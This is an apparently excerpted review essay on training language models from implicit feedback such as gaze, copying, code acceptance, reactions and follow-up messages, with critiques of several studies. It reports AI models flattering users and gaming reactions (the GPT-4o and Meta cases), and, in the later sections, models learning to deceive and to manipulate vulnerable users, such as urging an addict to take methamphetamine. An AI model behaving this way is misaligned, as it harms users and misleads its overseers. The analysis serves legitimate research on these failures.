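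Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, put predicted gaze to a second use. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model gets one score for a whole answer, with no indication of which tokens earned it. They used predicted gaze to divide the score among the tokens, and report that training needed fewer steps to reach the same or slightly better performance. This use is more modest because gaze affects only how the score is divided, not the score itself. The case for gaze still depends on whether it divides the score better than a simple rule, such as one based on word length.

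### Real gaze as a weight

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, avoided the main objection by using recordings of real readers. They had 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recordings of 38 people who each read one sentence from every pair. They trained a language model with DPO to pick the grammatical sentence and added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

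total loss = DPO loss + α × similarity × gaze difference

Similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how alike the model's internal representations of the two sentences are. Gaze difference is the distance between one person's eye-movement measures for the grammatical sentence and another person's for the ungrammatical one. The constant α sets the term's weight in the loss. If α is 1 and the similarity is 0.9, two readers whose eyes behaved almost alike (a difference of 0.5) add 0.45 to the loss. Two who behaved very differently (a difference of 3) add 2.7, so training pushes the two representations apart much more strongly.

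A distance is never negative, so it doesn't show which sentence was harder to read. The model learns that from the label, and gaze only affects how much the pair counts. The trained model doesn't need gaze data. The table shows how often it classified new sentences correctly.

| Training | Sentences like those in training | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO, text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
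| DPO and similarity, without gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO, similarity and gaze of individual readers | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| DPO, similarity and gaze averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |

The similarity term alone produced about half of the improvement over text-only DPO. The other half, four to six points, is better evidence for gaze than anything in the GazeReward paper, because the comparison keeps the rest of the method the same. Reading research would also predict a gain here, since ungrammatical sentences interrupt reading.

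The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the gaze data. Gaze difference multiplies the similarity term, so removing it also changes the term's overall weight. A change in weight could also explain why averaging over readers didn't help, although averaging should cancel out the large differences between people. Two individuals differ more than two averages do, so the term has more weight when the software compares individuals. Shuffling the gaze differences among the sentence pairs would keep the overall weight the same and test whether it matters which pair gets which value.

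Bondar and colleagues also generated predicted eye movements for 30 more pairs. The resulting models scored 76.2 and 73.5 percent, about the same as without gaze. The test was small, and the predictions did not include fixation durations.

The positive result may not extend to chatbots, because two fluent answers rarely differ in grammar.

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland et al. (2024) gave eye movements more influence by using them as feedback for DPO itself. They trained language models this way to write text with a chosen sentiment. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is specific to that task and dataset.

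Predicted gaze makes the most sense when the goal is to control how hard a text is to read. Säuberli and colleagues (2026) use a gaze predictor to steer a language model toward easier or harder text, both of which a language teacher might want. The objection about missing news doesn't apply here because the aim is to change how hard the text is for readers in general, not to learn what one reader thought. The developer still has to check that the predictor stays accurate on text optimized using its predictions, and can do so by having new people read that text.

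### Four kinds of silence

Unlike predicted gaze, product logs record what actual users did. But most users do nothing that reveals an opinion. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but not needed a copy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for this problem called ImplicitRM. They assume that a person copies an answer only if they liked it and were also disposed to copy. This gives four groups, three of which look identical in the log:

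| | Disposed to copy | Not disposed to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Disliked the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

The method trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates L, the probability that a user likes the answer, and the other estimates D, the probability that the user is disposed to copy. A copied answer counts as certainly liked. For an answer that nobody copied, the method uses Bayes' rule:

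P(liked | not copied) = L × (1 − D) / (1 − L × D)

The liking network then learns from these probabilities, the other network learns from the matching ones, and the process repeats. Suppose that L is 0.6 for three answers:

| Type of answer | D | Probability that the user liked it, if they didn't copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Factual explanation | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Casual conversation | 0.05 | 0.59 |

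When a user doesn't copy an answer, this counts heavily against the answer if it is code but hardly at all if it is conversation. This is much more sensible than treating every uncopied answer as a failure, and it resembles the correction search engines make for results that few people see.

Only the product L × D can be estimated from the log. If people copy a kind of answer 18 percent of the time, L could be 0.6 and D 0.3, or the other way around, and more data won't settle which. The method's formulas are also symmetric in the two networks, so swapping what they have learned would fit the log equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but only by assuming that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are already correct. To find out which network has learned liking, a company would need other evidence, such as answers from a sample of users.

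### When people copy what they dislike

ImplicitRM also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention accidental clicks. But people also copy bad answers on purpose. They copy code to test it, a doubtful claim to check it elsewhere, or a clumsy draft because rewriting it is quicker than starting again.

Suppose a chatbot answers hard programming questions, and 40 percent of its programs work. Users copy 80 percent of the working programs and 60 percent of the broken ones, because they can spot some of the faults by reading. Then 53 percent of the copied programs are broken (0.36 / (0.32 + 0.36)), and ImplicitRM would record all of them as certainly liked. Copying shows that an answer looked worth trying, not that it satisfied the user. A log would be more useful if it also recorded what happened next, such as whether the user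 came back with an error message.

The tests could not reveal this problem, because all the copying was simulated. Several members of the team work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, but the study used three public datasets of rated answers instead of product logs. The team split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked and then hid some of the likes, so no disliked answer was ever copied in the simulation.

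According to the paper, the team chose at random which likes to hide. If so, every liked answer was equally likely to be copied, whatever its content, and the test left out the difference between code and conversation that motivates the method. The proof and the simulation also make different assumptions. The proof treats liking a given answer and the disposition to act as independent, while the simulation makes people more likely to act when they like the answer.

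Within these limits, ImplicitRM outperformed the other methods. It explained 31 percent of the variation on the first dataset, 52 percent on the second and 79 percent on the third. The best competing methods explained 28, 48 and 75 percent, and the simplest method, which treats every uncopied answer as disliked, explained 12, 15 and 55 percent. Part of the gain over the simplest method may come from the scale of the predictions. If users copy half of what they like, that method learns probabilities about half as large as they should be, which lowers its score even if it ranks the answers correctly.

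The team also used the third dataset's reward models to train chatbots. In one test, one chatbot replied safely to 93 percent of harmful requests, compared with 84 percent when it was trained with the simplest reward model. However, "liked" in that dataset meant harmless, so the simulated users copied safe answers. A real person who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software is more likely to copy the answer that explains how. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover hidden safety labels, but it provides no evidence that training on what real people copy would make a chatbot safer.

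### What developers say they train on

Coding assistants have the clearest behavioral signal, because they offer a suggestion and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. The company Cursor described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) how it trains its autocomplete model on these decisions. In its example, the model receives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

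0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that people accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer bad ones.

This reward is well designed because it penalizes rejection. A model that earned points only for acceptances would interrupt constantly. Outside evidence also gives some support for using acceptance as a signal. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) found that GitHub Copilot users felt more productive when they accepted a larger share of its suggestions. That share predicted their reported productivity better than how long the accepted code survived.

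Programmers can misjudge their own productivity, though. In an early 2025 experiment by the research organization METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools then available, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the gap between belief and performance is still a reason to check whether the suggestions programmers accept lead to working code.

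Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions to its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a "love" reaction, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28 percent in a live test. They call reactions implicit feedback, although clicking on a heart is close to a judgment. They also report that the model learned to earn the reward without being more useful, so they had to balance that reward carefully against the other two.

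In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Users had liked the model in a small live test before the launch. Several testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

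If ratings that people give deliberately can do this, dwell time and return visits are unlikely to be safer. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it cares more about whether people get done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI was describing how it measures success, not how it trains its models. But a company that chooses between versions of a model by their return rates is also optimizing for return visits, only more slowly, and Meta's survey of video viewers suggests that return visits can have little to do with whether people found their time well spent.

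### Models that learn to work on the user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of stronger optimization. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to get good ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

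When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models also learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well toward everyone else. A company that looks at average ratings might not notice. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest reply gets an average rating of 0.6 from everyone, and a manipulative one gets 1.0 from vulnerable users and 0.2 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average to 0.216, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2 percent would raise it to 0.608, which would look like a slight improvement.

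Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations, or mixing in safety training, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. These methods may therefore not be enough to make a risky signal safe to train on.

These users were simulated by language models, and real people may react differently to manipulation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports experiments with real people. After ordinary training on human feedback, a model's answers were correct no more often than before, but people with limited time became more likely to approve wrong ones. Their rate of false approvals rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks.

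In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. The models' social media posts attracted 7.5 percent more engagement and contained 189 percent more disinformation. All three studies used choices or ratings as feedback. Nobody has shown that training on gaze or dwell time would lead to the same behavior, but the conditions for it are at least as favorable, since a user can linger over an answer without approving of it.

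### Follow-up messages

Researchers disagree about whether to train models on users' follow-up messages, such as "no, I meant the other file". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, found such feedback in up to 30 percent of the conversations they checked by hand, and models trained on automatically extracted examples improved. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of the feedback helped on short, carefully designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and that its usefulness depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. Both findings can be true, because a correction often identifies the fault, which makes it more informative than a pause, but a complaint may follow a reasonable answer to a vague question. Satisfied people also often write nothing, so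 follow-up messages are better for finding out what went wrong than for measuring how often answers succeed.

### Consent, and knowing about the recording

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write that predicted gaze raises no privacy concerns, which is fair as long as the people whose gaze was originally recorded agreed to take part. Logging real users does raise privacy concerns, especially through a webcam, because eye movements can identify a person and few people would guess that a record of them rereading a sentence is used to train a product. Telling them is necessary for meaningful consent, but it can also change what they do. In *Eyes wide shut* (Risko and Kingstone, 2011), people left in a room with a swimsuit calendar looked at it less if they were wearing an eye tracker. A later study by the same group, *Wearable computing* (2015), found that this effect disappeared in less than ten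 minutes and returned when something drew people's attention back to the tracker. A notice at sign-up might therefore distort the data only briefly, but people would behave naturally again because they had forgotten about the recording, which is hardly informed consent. A visible reminder would keep them informed but make their gaze less natural.
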